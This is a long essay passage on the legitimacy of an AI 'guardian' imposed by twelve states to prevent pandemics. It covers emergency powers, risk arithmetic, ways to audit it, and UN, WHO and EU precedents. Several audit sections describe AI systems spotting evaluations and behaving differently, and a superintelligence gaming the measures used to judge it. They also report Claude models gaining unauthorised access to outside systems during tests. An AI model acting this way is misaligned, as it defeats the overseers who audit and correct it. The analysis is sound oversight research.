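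Defenders of acting first could answer that the emergency is the temporary lack of joint rules. Lazar and Wallace say that emergency powers exist to fill occasional gaps in what a state can normally do. In the worked case, the gap is the three years before joint rules can exist. The danger may be permanent, but the gap closes once other states have had time to decide. The guardian's emergency authority should end then, even if the world is no safer.

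This description also helps distinguish states that cannot yet decide from states that will not agree. Suppose Brazil has had no time to debate the pathogen list. Brazil then resembles the unconscious patient, and the twelve may enforce the list there for now. If Brazil's congress later debates the list and rejects it, continued enforcement overrides Brazil's decision. The comparison with the patient is imperfect even at the start, because the twelve could ask Brazilians for a quick provisional answer.

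In an interview on the People Power Politics Podcast, Lazar says concentrated power is necessary only if nothing else could do the job and it plausibly would. She argues that an authoritarian turn in one country would do little about climate change because the climate is global. A guardian would be more likely to succeed because it would work everywhere. But if human inspectors and DNA screening could do most of the job just as quickly, necessity could justify the guardian only on the basis of the extra risk it removed.

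In a later article on Mittiga's book, Lazar argues that the book's claims fail every step of a necessity test and that apocalyptic framing can distract readers from facts and logic. Citing a 2% yearly chance of a billion deaths could also distract them, even if the figure is right.

Proportionality would rule out much of what the permanent designs include. An interim guardian could pause suspicious DNA orders and the largest training runs without destroying anyone's equipment. It would not need safeguards to stop later generations from amending it.

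Even this guardian would do more than a Roman dictator, who was supposed to leave Rome's institutions as he found them. A post on Notice & Comment defends a proposal to allow transformative emergency powers as well as restorative ones, though under strict limits. It argues that American and European policymakers have already used emergency powers in economic policy in ways that do not fit the traditional doctrine. The guardian would need an extension of this kind because it would introduce a form of enforcement that has never existed.

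### The price of waiting three years

The argument for haste is that the chance of catastrophe over the three years is 5.9% without the guardian and 0.6% with it. But the second figure leaves out any danger the guardian itself creates. *Why Climate Action Demands Democracy* warns that solutions based on unchecked power bring their own risks of catastrophe. The guardian might mistake a hospital network for an attacker and disable it across a continent. One of the twelve governments might capture it and use it to dominate the others. A badly written rule might block research on a vaccine that the world later needed, with no way to lift the ban in time.

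The table adds the yearly chance of such disasters to the 0.2% that remains when the guardian works, and treats them as equally bad.

| Yearly risk without the guardian | Yearly risk the guardian adds | Three-year risk if the twelve wait | Three-year risk if they act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 1.8 percentage points | 5.9% | 5.9% |
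| 2% | 2.5 percentage points | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 0.2% | None | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Acting first is safer only if the guardian adds less than about 1.8 percentage points of yearly risk. A risk of that size is plausible for a new system with more coercive power than any state. If the twelve could use the three years to test the guardian and make it safer, they would have another reason to wait.

The last row assumes the twelve have overestimated the danger tenfold. The true yearly risk is then 0.2%, the same as the risk that remains with the guardian, so the guardian prevents nothing and any danger it adds makes the world less safe. The twelve might instead expect the guardian to remove nine-tenths of whatever risk exists, which would reduce the three-year risk from 0.6% to 0.06%. That reduction is about a tenth of the benefit they had promised.

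Uncertainty about the estimate also matters. If the twelve think the true annual risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, and the guardian would leave a risk of 0.2% in either case, its expected benefit falls to 0.9 percentage points a year. They should then wait if waiting would add more than that.

Mistakes that nobody can undo change the calculation again, because they keep doing harm after the three years. Suppose acting in haste leaves a flaw in the rules that keeps the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.4% permanently, whereas joint drafting would have produced a guardian with a yearly risk of 0.2%. Acting first is safer in the early years, but after about 27 years the total chance of a catastrophe is the same on both paths, and from then on acting first is worse. Most of this added risk disappears if the other states can correct the flaw when they come to approve the rules. Giving those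 states real power to change the guardian at that point would therefore make it safer as well as more legitimate.

### Who declares the emergency

The twelve states would give themselves power over everyone else by declaring the emergency. They would also estimate the danger and judge when it had passed. Even if they were honest, they would be deciding in their own favour at each step. Levinson and Balkin describe a similar pattern in the United States, where the president generally announces a crisis and Congress then grants the president new powers.

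Lazar adds that concentrated power attracts people who want to take it over. Supporters of an emergency regime tend to imagine that someone who shares their aims will be in charge, and rarely explain how that person would gain or keep power. The governments of the twelve states will change, and a future leader might care more about the guardian's reach than about preventing pandemics.

The usual reply is to let one body declare the emergency and another hold the power, as Rome did when the Senate called for a dictator and a consul named him. *The Inevitability of Emergency Powers* (2024) discusses how constitutions divide this authority. The US Constitution's only emergency provision implicitly gives Congress the power to suspend habeas corpus, and Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled against Lincoln for suspending it without Congress. In South Korea the president may declare martial law, but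 the National Assembly can end it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, members of the Assembly got past soldiers and police and voted within hours to lift it, and he complied before morning.

In the worked case, the declaring body could consist of people from the excluded states who had no part in running the guardian. They would examine the evidence for the 2% figure and could then declare an emergency for a fixed period. The guardian would stop at the end of that period unless they renewed the declaration. A two-month delay while they decided would add about 0.3 percentage points of risk, so it would be better to set up the body before the guardian was ready.

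The Ideas Letter's *Post-Technocratic Pathways for Responding to Emergencies* recommends this kind of preparation for pandemics, with citizens' assemblies discussing in advance how a government should respond and which rights it must always preserve. Ireland's assembly on abortion spent six months on the subject before the 2018 referendum. Assemblies on a guardian could also deliberate for months while engineers were still building it, but their role would be only consultative unless their conclusions bound the twelve states.

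A separate declaring body could also be too cautious. The Ideas Letter uses the term "executive underreach" for leaders who could deal with a crisis but choose not to, and cites Jair Bolsonaro's and Donald Trump's responses to COVID-19. Members of the declaring body might refuse approval because they resent the twelve, and a catastrophe might follow. But if the twelve could overrule the body, the twelve would again be the judges of their own emergency. South Korea's soldiers could hesitate to use force against legislators, whereas a guardian would carry on unless its makers had designed it to stop. They would therefore have to build it so that it could not start or continue without the declaring body's approval.

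## Whether anyone can show that a disaster was prevented

When Congress approved Lincoln's military orders in August 1861, its members had seen the danger for themselves. A Confederate army had won a battle about thirty miles from Washington the month before, and some members had ridden out to watch. But if the guardian worked, the twelve states would be asking the excluded states to vote on it after three years without a disaster.

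Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, observes that theories of crisis government mostly deal with threats that are imminent or already present. Under these theories, a government is excused for breaking the normal rules if people approve after seeing the emergency. But a government that acts on a forecast and succeeds prevents the emergency that was supposed to justify its actions. Slate proposes a theory of crisis government based on foresight, drawing on the Talmud's discussion of how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Any such theory allows a government to act before the danger appears, but people then have to judge a forecast instead of an outcome.

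The paradox is most serious for the prevention view, which bases the right to rule on results. It also affects the emergency view, because a later vote is a poor safeguard if the voters know little more than they did at the start.

### What quiet years can show

Suppose the excluded states want to know whether the guardian has cut the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.2% or left it at 2%. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 0.998 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and it measures how strongly the evidence favours one claim over the other. If the ratio is 1, the evidence favours neither. After T years without a catastrophe, the ratio is (0.998/0.98)^T.

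The ratio would be about 1.06 after the three years of drafting and about 1.1 after five years. Someone who had thought the two claims equally likely would then put the chance that the guardian works at 52%. Reaching a ratio of 10, a common threshold for strong evidence, would take about 127 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe is ten times as likely in any given year at 2% as at 0.2%, so a single one would cancel the evidence from those 127 years.

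A third possibility is that the risk was 0.2% all along and the guardian made no difference. Quiet years are as likely under this hypothesis as they are if the guardian works, so the likelihood ratio between the two stays at 1 however many pass. A long enough run of quiet years could show that the risk is low, but not that the guardian lowered it.

The record from before the guardian was introduced could help separate these cases. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be about 2.5 times as likely if the yearly risk were 0.2% as if it were 2%. The twelve states would reply that cheap DNA synthesis and capable AI are new, so the past is a poor guide. They might well be right, but their 2% would then come from a model of how disasters might happen rather than from a count of past disasters.

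### Counting what the guardian blocked

The guardian's makers would have a more impressive number to show, the number of acts it had stopped. Suppose its log records 40 blocked attempts to make a listed pathogen. If each attempt independently had a chance p of ending in catastrophe, the chance that the guardian averted at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^40.

| Chance that one attempt would have caused a catastrophe | Chance that the guardian averted at least one |
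|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

The same log could therefore support almost any conclusion, depending on a figure that nobody observed because the guardian intervened. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 and infected nobody, apparently because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. A guardian that stopped the cult beforehand would have recorded that it had prevented a biological attack on one of the world's largest cities. The cult was still dangerous, though, and killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground two years later.

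Independent specialists could narrow the range by examining what the guardian had seized. They could work out whether the organism was viable and whether the people involved had any way to spread it. In a few cases the answer might be fairly clear, for example if the group had finished a weapon and chosen a date. Most blocks would come much earlier, when a customer had only ordered some DNA and might still have lost interest or been caught by the police.

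A change in the number of blocks is also hard to interpret. If the number fell from 40 a year to 5, the guardian might have deterred attackers, or attackers might have learned to evade it. Because the guardian decides which orders count as attempts, a stricter setting would increase the number even if the danger stayed the same.

### Planted threats and near misses

Auditors can test how well the guardian detects danger without waiting for a real attack. They could order disguised fragments of a listed pathogen, or begin a training run that breaches the cap, and see whether it intervenes. The twelve states' estimates assume that the guardian removes nine-tenths of the risk. If it caught all of 29 independently planted threats, auditors could reject, at the 95% confidence level, a miss rate of 10% or more for such threats. If it caught all of 300, they could reject a miss rate of 1% or more.

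Tests of this kind can reveal failures that go unnoticed while no disaster occurs. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The United States had not lost an airliner to terrorists since 2001, and many travellers had presumably given the screeners some of the credit.

However, auditors can plant only the kinds of threat they have thought of, and attackers will look for others. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently when it believes the danger is real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists among its limitations that the models may notice evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Even a perfect score would show only that the AI could stop an attack, not that anyone had been planning one.

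Near misses are events that could have become catastrophes but did not, such as a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory and infects nobody. They happen more often than catastrophes, so they provide evidence sooner. If inspectors had recorded about 20 near misses a year before the guardian began operating and 2 in its first year, they could be confident that something had changed.

The number of incidents found depends on where people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth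 was in transcripts that the search had missed, and Anthropic noticed the gap only while collecting material for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

A guardian would probably detect more near misses than earlier inspectors did, so the recorded number could rise in its first year even as the danger fell. Near misses are also a good measure only if they rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe. If a guardian stopped every careless amateur but overlooked one well-funded group, its near-miss figures would look excellent even though that group could still cause a catastrophe.

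### Comparing guarded and unguarded regions

Medical researchers learn what would have happened without a drug by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others. The twelve states could similarly run the guardian in half the world and compare the two halves. If the danger arises equally in both and the guardian removes nine-tenths of it where it operates, about 91% of catastrophes would start in the unguarded half, compared with 50% if the guardian does nothing. One catastrophe that started in the unguarded half would therefore give a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and it would take four, all starting there, to pass 10.

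Nobody would want to gather evidence that way, but the comparison could work for smaller and more frequent events, such as laboratory leaks. Researchers would still have to account for attackers who moved to the unguarded half, because this would make the guardian look more effective than it was. A pandemic that began there would also spread to the guarded half.

The millennium bug shows how such comparisons can remain disputed. Before 2000, governments and companies spent an estimated several hundred billion dollars repairing programs that stored the year as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had done much less and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries depended less on old computer systems and had benefited from software that others had repaired.

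The twelve states could use the guardian only within their own borders at first, then extend it to other countries as those countries' parliaments approved it. This would give those countries a real choice and allow some comparison between countries with and without the guardian. But the countries that volunteered would probably differ from the rest. If those with careful laboratories joined first, the guardian would get credit for precautions they were already taking.

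### Proof that the guardian keeps to its list

Testing cannot establish the near-perfect reliability that Forethought demands. Even to show that a guardian misses fewer than one threat in a million, auditors would need about three million trials without a miss. Forethought therefore hopes for backups, error correction and formally verified software, which engineers have mathematically proved to follow its specification. Such a proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases nobody tested.

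The proof shows only that the software meets its specification. Engineers can state precisely that the guardian must never block a DNA order unless the order contains a sequence on the list, and they might be able to prove that the software obeys this rule. That proof would also assume that the hardware works and that the guardian receives accurate information about the order. Nobody has a comparable definition of a training run that would produce an uncontrollable AI, so nobody could prove that the guardian stops every such run.

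Formal proof is therefore more promising as evidence of restraint than of prevention. Restraint also matters for output legitimacy, because Scharpf's definition includes limits on what those in power may do. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees of restraint. It argues that people should not currently trust any government with this power, since surveillance that can find terrorists can also find political dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits.

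A guardian could prevent every pandemic for a century and still fail Forethought's condition. The twelve states could not meet it by promising to use the guardian responsibly, because the guarantee has to hold no matter who governs them later.

Forethought also worries that if every nightwatchman were identical, one bug could affect them all. Using different designs would limit the damage from any one flaw but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. If each of ten designs had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was seriously flawed would be 9.6%. Auditors would also have to examine ten systems instead of one.

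### METR and Anthropic's claim of low risk

Outsiders already have to judge whether an AI developer has kept the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that the company has done so for the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the worst kinds of undetected misalignment are very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

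METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that the company had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

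A guardian's makers could hardly offer the same reassurance that their system was too weak to cause a catastrophe, because it would have to be powerful enough to stop determined attackers anywhere in the world. They would have to rely on safeguards and training, the parts of Anthropic's case that persuaded METR least.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. METR had much greater access for other work, but it could not publish everything it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, but let METR disclose the redaction. Much of the redacted evidence had several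 plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

METR, which had the same access, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review (2026), METR had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

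Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to speak of verifying companies' claims about risk, because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to investigate as scientists do and to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other researchers could then reach their own conclusions and tell whether an evaluator had been incompetent or too friendly to the company.

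Cotra adds that outside scientists have different incentives from company employees, because a catastrophe would harm them but they have much less to gain from rapid progress. Similarly, people outside the twelve states would suffer from the guardian's mistakes without sharing the power it gave its makers, so they would have good reason to look for its faults.

### When only the guardian can judge the measures

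Raz's account of authority does not require people to understand how an authority reasons, as long as they can judge whether obeying it serves them well. Rost accepts that people can make this judgment about central banks and public health agencies. Researchers could also evaluate COMPAS, the program that Wisconsin judges consulted in sentencing, even though its developer kept the method secret. They found that it predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. They could make that comparison because they knew which defendants had later reoffended.

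For a guardian, the corresponding outcome is a disaster that did not happen. Rost adds that a superintelligence could foresee and influence the measures people would use to judge it. For example, if governments renewed its mandate when it blocked many attempts, it could classify more orders as attempts.

Rost argues that human auditors who try to choose better measures face a regress. To credit the guardian with good results, people need an independent evaluation based on measures that capture what they care about. Judging whether the measures do so may require abilities that the guardian has and its overseers lack. The guardian could then be the only one able to judge whether its own performance was tested well. People could consult a second superintelligence, but they would need a way to evaluate that system too.

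Anthropic already has a mild version of this problem. When it searched its 481 million transcripts for misconduct by Claude, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The August risk report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may have done both reviews well, but someone who distrusts Claude has little reason to be reassured by them.

The regress ends wherever people can complete a check themselves. Auditors who plant 300 orders can count how many arrive in the post without understanding how the guardian caught the others. They still need to know whether those orders resemble the attacks that matter most, which is Rost's worry. This problem is probably more serious for AI training than for pathogens, because biologists know a good deal about which organisms are dangerous, whereas nobody has seen a training run produce an uncontrollable superintelligence.

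### What "demonstrably" can mean

Nobody could show that a guardian has stopped a particular disaster that would otherwise have happened, except in the rare case of a finished weapon and a settled plan. People who say that a guardian demonstrably prevents disaster could more reasonably mean that the danger was real, that the guardian can stop it and that the guardian does nothing else. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

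In the worked case, suppose outside specialists put the yearly risk without the guardian between 0.2% and 2%, and half of that risk comes from kinds of attack that auditors can imitate. In tests, the guardian stops at least 99% of those attacks. If the twelve states claim no credit for the other half, they can say the guardian reduces the yearly risk by about 0.1 to 1 percentage point. At a billion deaths per catastrophe, that means one million to ten million fewer expected deaths a year. More testing would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about how high the risk would be without the guardian.

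Even the lower figure is a strong reason to want a guardian, provided the guardian does not create a comparable danger. But the figure is a forecast, and how far it can be trusted depends on whether people with no stake in the answer have had a chance to challenge it. The twelve states cannot fill that role. The auditors should include appointees of the excluded states, choose the planted threats, and see the unredacted evidence.

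They should also be able to publish their conclusions without the twelve states' permission. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. If a developer uses such a veto, the public may never learn that the review existed, so published reviews could be more favourable on average than all the reviews evaluators wrote. Where evidence has to stay secret, the excluded states would have to trust whoever had seen it, which is easier if they chose that person.

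The auditors and the twelve states should also agree on which results would count as failure before anyone switches the guardian on. Otherwise its makers could cite a rise in blocked attempts as proof that it was needed and a fall as proof that it was working. Under the prevention view, the excluded 60% need no part in writing the rules, but they would have good reason to believe that the rules prevented anything only if they helped set these tests.

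## What happened when world bodies made binding rules in an emergency

In the worked case, twelve governments bind the rest of the world because of a danger that only they have measured. Most countries have already experienced a milder version of this. Since 2001, the UN Security Council has several times imposed permanent laws on every state in the name of preventing disaster. The Council has 15 members, and five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have permanent seats and a veto. The UN Charter obliges all member states to carry out the Council's decisions.

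### A world law in 17 days

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373. It required every state to criminalize financing or supporting terrorists, freeze the assets of people involved in terrorism, tighten its borders and share intelligence. Until then, the Council had mainly responded to particular conflicts. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that the Council began to legislate with this resolution, because the new duties applied to all states, were not tied to a particular situation and had no end date.

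The United States wrote most of the text, with some help from the United Kingdom, and the Council held no public debate. Much of the content came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only a minority of states had ratified, so the Council bound the other states to obligations they had been free to decline. Hardly anyone objected at the time. Colombia had a seat on the Council, and its deputy ambassador, Andrés Franco, later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" Some international lawyers concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers, but its permanent members have always denied this.

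The resolution required little change from China and Russia and none from its main author, the United States, which was in effect exporting its own laws. Weaker Western democracies tightened their security laws in ways that eroded constitutional rights, and the governments of some smaller developing countries used the new provisions against their domestic opponents.

### The blacklists and the Kadi judgment

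The Council also kept a list of suspected terrorists. It had started the list in 1999 to pressure the Taliban, and after September 2001 it added hundreds of names. A committee of Council members listed people at the request of governments, often on secret evidence, and every state then had to freeze their money and refuse them entry. The people listed could not appeal to any court at the UN. Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen whom the committee listed in 2006, could not get home from Sudan and lived for more than a year in Canada's embassy in Khartoum. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared his situation to that of the accused man in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge.

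Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was put on the UN Security Council's sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets within days. He sued, and in September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him. The judges held that EU law has to respect fundamental rights even when it implements a Security Council resolution, and that the EU had given Kadi no hearing and no effective way to challenge the evidence. They did not claim any power to review the Security Council itself. European governments now faced a conflict between their duties under the UN Charter and the rulings of their own court.

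Kreuder-Sonnen's *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, published in E-International Relations, describes how sympathetic states, human rights lawyers and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had by then joined the few campaigning groups that began the opposition, and how the Security Council gradually gave way. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests to be removed from the al-Qaida list. Since 2011, when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or one member refers the case to the Council.

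Kadi came off the list in October 2012, eleven years after he went on it. In 2013 the European Court ruled in his favour again and found that the UN's improved procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection.

### Resolution 1540 and its objectors

The closest precedent for a guardian's list of banned pathogens is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in April 2004. It requires states to outlaw attempts by terrorists or other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed to make them. The consultation took longer this time. President George W. Bush asked for a resolution in September 2003, and the permanent members negotiated a draft among themselves for several months. The Council then held an open debate shortly before the vote, in which states without a seat could speak.

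A sizeable group of countries objected during the debate, most of them members of the Non-Aligned Movement, including Brazil, India and Pakistan. They argued that the Charter gave the Council no authority to legislate, that the Council was overriding the sovereignty of other UN members, and that one body should not both write rules and enforce them. Supporters replied that nothing threatened humanity more than such weapons in terrorist hands, and dismissed the Charter concerns as "legal niceties". The objectors won a few changes to the wording. The Council then passed the resolution unanimously, with votes from Brazil and Pakistan, which held temporary seats that year. India was not on the Council, so it had no vote.

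Most critics objected to who had made the rule, not to keeping plague away from terrorists. On the authorship view, that objection is enough to deny the Council a right to rule, however sensible the ban. But most governments soon dropped this objection. When the Council legislated again in 2014, against traveling abroad to join terrorist groups, hardly anyone outside universities protested.

In *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021) attribute the decline in opposition to Resolution 1540 largely to factors other than persuasion. The committee overseeing the resolution made its work look routine by asking states for the kind of progress reports they already sent to other UN bodies and by putting governments that needed help in touch with established organisations. The Security Council also never punished states that deliberately failed to comply,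 even when they were years late with reports due within six months. A government that disliked the resolution could ignore much of it, so it had little reason to keep fighting it.

Heupel and colleagues also caution that the Council has passed only three such laws, plus their follow-ups, so states may have accepted these uses of the power without accepting the power in general.

### The World Health Organization in 2003 and 2009

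The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot coerce anyone, and its emergency measures are formally only recommendations, but they have sometimes been hard to refuse. Before 2003, WHO could publish information on an outbreak only with the approval of the country concerned, so any government could block WHO warnings about its own outbreaks.

SARS, a new form of pneumonia, spread from China, infecting 8,096 people and killing 774. In March 2003 WHO issued a global alert, and in April it advised travellers to stay away from Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, without asking the governments involved. It later extended such warnings to ten areas, including parts of Canada, and publicly rebuked China for withholding information. No treaty or vote had given it these powers. *The Washington Post*, which Kreuder-Sonnen quotes, likened WHO to the unelected leader of a lifeboat who "gave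 orders that no one wanted to be the first to disobey". The affected governments protested in public while working to meet WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings.

Human-to-human transmission of SARS ended within months, and most states credited WHO, though luck may have helped, since SARS was not very contagious. The success ended a deadlock over new International Health Regulations. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's *WHO decides on the exception?*, member states had been discussing the regulations since the mid-1990s but could not agree on how to deal with unknown diseases. In 2005 they adopted a revision that lets WHO's Director-General, after hearing a committee of experts, declare an international health emergency and recommend how states should respond.

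This sequence is the closest match to what defenders of acting first have in mind. A body acted without authorisation in response to a sudden danger, and two years later the World Health Assembly, where every member state has one vote, decided which of the new powers to keep. States could also reject the regulations or enter reservations. However, the Assembly voted after the response had succeeded, on a proposal from the organisation that would gain the power.

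Margaret Chan was the first Director-General to use the new authority, declaring an emergency over swine flu on 25 April 2009. She kept the names of her expert committee secret, except for the chair's, to shield the members from outside pressure. In early May WHO removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and on 11 June it declared a pandemic. Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if WHO did so, and the declaration directly triggered eleven of them. The disease turned out to be fairly mild, and many of the doses went unused.

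WHO did not publish the committee's names until August 2010, when several members turned out to have ties to pharmaceutical companies. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had already held an inquiry and condemned the lack of transparency. A review committee that WHO appointed reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the decisions, though it also criticised the secrecy. The case illustrates Schmidt's point about throughput. Chan may have made a defensible decision with the information she had, but outsiders could not tell because the procedure was closed.

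### The euro crisis

The organisations discussed so far could at least point to results. According to Scharpf, the European Central Bank relied on results for its legitimacy and stopped producing them in the euro crisis. Voters had very little control over the bank, because changing its rules required a treaty amendment ratified by every EU country. Its justification was the belief that an independent bank that kept prices stable would bring steady growth throughout the euro area.

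But a single interest rate could not suit such different economies. It was too high for Germany, which went through a long recession from 2001 to 2005, and too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, where cheap credit led to unsustainable booms. Scharpf stresses that the Bank kept to its mandate throughout, and that the economic theory behind the mandate was at fault. A guardian could fail in the same way if it enforced its list of pathogens flawlessly but the next pandemic came from an organism its makers had considered harmless.

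The "Troika" of the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and the European Commission set strict conditions on the rescue loans to indebted states. Before Portugal's 2011 election, every party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the conditions whoever won. In July 2012 Scharpf concluded that the rescue had disabled national democracy and failed on its own terms, so neither input nor output could justify it. That same month the Bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Borrowing costs fell and the currency survived, which may have restored some of the lost output legitimacy, but input legitimacy was still missing. In 2015 Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum, and about a week later their government accepted a new austerity programme.

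The creditors also took voters into account. Heupel and colleagues report an early 2012 survey in which Germans opposed bailout payments by 61% to 28%, and they argue that the German government followed its voters rather closely. When the Greek finance minister said that his voters had given him a mandate to resist austerity, his German counterpart replied, "It is my mandate against yours." Polling also suggests that the largest group of EU citizens, counted across all member states, favored combining aid for the worst-hit countries with more public spending, but they did not get that policy.

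### Which powers lasted

Kreuder-Sonnen's book *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) compares six cases, two each from the Security Council, the WHO and the EU. By his definition, an organisation uses emergency powers when it widens its own discretion, restricts the rights of those it governs and justifies both as necessary. For each case he asks whether the power became permanent, which he calls a ratchet, or opponents contained it, a rollback.

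| Organisation | Emergency power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Legislating for all states | Permanent, with new laws in 2004 and 2014 |
| Security Council | Blacklisting people without appeal | Contained by new review procedures, including the Ombudsperson |
| WHO | Acting on SARS without states' consent | Permanent under the 2005 regulations |
| WHO | Managing the 2009 influenza emergency in secret | Contained by new rules on procedure and conflicts of interest |
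| EU | Attaching strict conditions to rescue loans | Largely permanent after a treaty amendment |
| EU | Central Bank support for indebted governments | Upheld by the European Court in 2015 |

Even the two rollbacks were partial. The Council still has its blacklist, and the Director-General can still declare an emergency.

Kreuder-Sonnen compares the two Security Council cases to test whether powerful states decide which emergency powers last. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, but they had to accept limits on the blacklists. In his summary for E-International Relations, he attributes the difference to which side could argue more credibly about proportionality. In 2004 people were still very afraid of terrorism, and the Council's legislation overrode only the sovereignty of states. The blacklists deprived individuals of rights that almost everyone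 recognises, and the main dispute over them took place between 2006 and 2012, when the fear had faded. The WHO cases also fit this explanation, since the response to SARS seemed a great success, while swine flu seemed a false alarm.

Vabulas (2020), reviewing Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), points out that what Kreuder-Sonnen calls a ratchet might be a reform if the old procedures were inadequate. That seems right about SARS, because few people would want to give governments back their veto over outbreak warnings. Vabulas also suspects that the consent of powerful states matters more than Kreuder-Sonnen allows. The opponents of the blacklists had good arguments, but they also had a court whose rulings bound 27 countries, while Brazil and India had only arguments. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of power.

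If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, a guardian that stopped individual scientists from working would be easier to challenge than one that only imposed duties on governments. The same argument implies that a guardian's success would help its opponents, because they do best when the public no longer feels threatened. People might cut back its powers because they had come to believe the danger was never serious.

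Kreuder-Sonnen's own view lies between the positions. He holds that an emergency can justify a temporary loss of input if the measures are a last resort and achieve something that milder ones could not, but that a permanent transfer of power needs some form of democratic approval. By that standard, the SARS powers did fairly well. Resolution 1373 has been in force for 25 years, and nobody has put it to a vote of all the states it binds.

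### How long inclusive negotiation takes

| Rule | Starting point | Adoption | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | September 2001 | September 2001 | 17 days |
| SARS travel warnings | March 2003 | April 2003 | About 3 weeks |
| Resolution 1540 | September 2003 | April 2004 | About 7 months |
| Revised International Health Regulations | 1995 | May 2005 | 10 years |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, main text | December 2021 | May 2025 | About 3½ years |
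| WHO Pandemic Agreement with its annex | December 2021 | Planned for May 2027 | About 5½ years |

The Pandemic Agreement is the closest thing to a test of the authorship view on a subject a guardian would cover. States began negotiating it during COVID-19, and WHO describes the text adopted on 20 May 2025 as the world's first pandemic agreement. It is still not in force, and states cannot sign it until they finish an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and what vaccines and medicines they receive in return.

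The Assembly was supposed to adopt that annex in May 2026 but extended the talks by a year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that the African states and the EU then put forward rival designs that differ over who holds the samples and data and when a company that uses them owes something in return. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged them to finish the annex. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) carried a similar appeal from one of the agreement's architects. But Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations said they saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. In November, governments again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment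 to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

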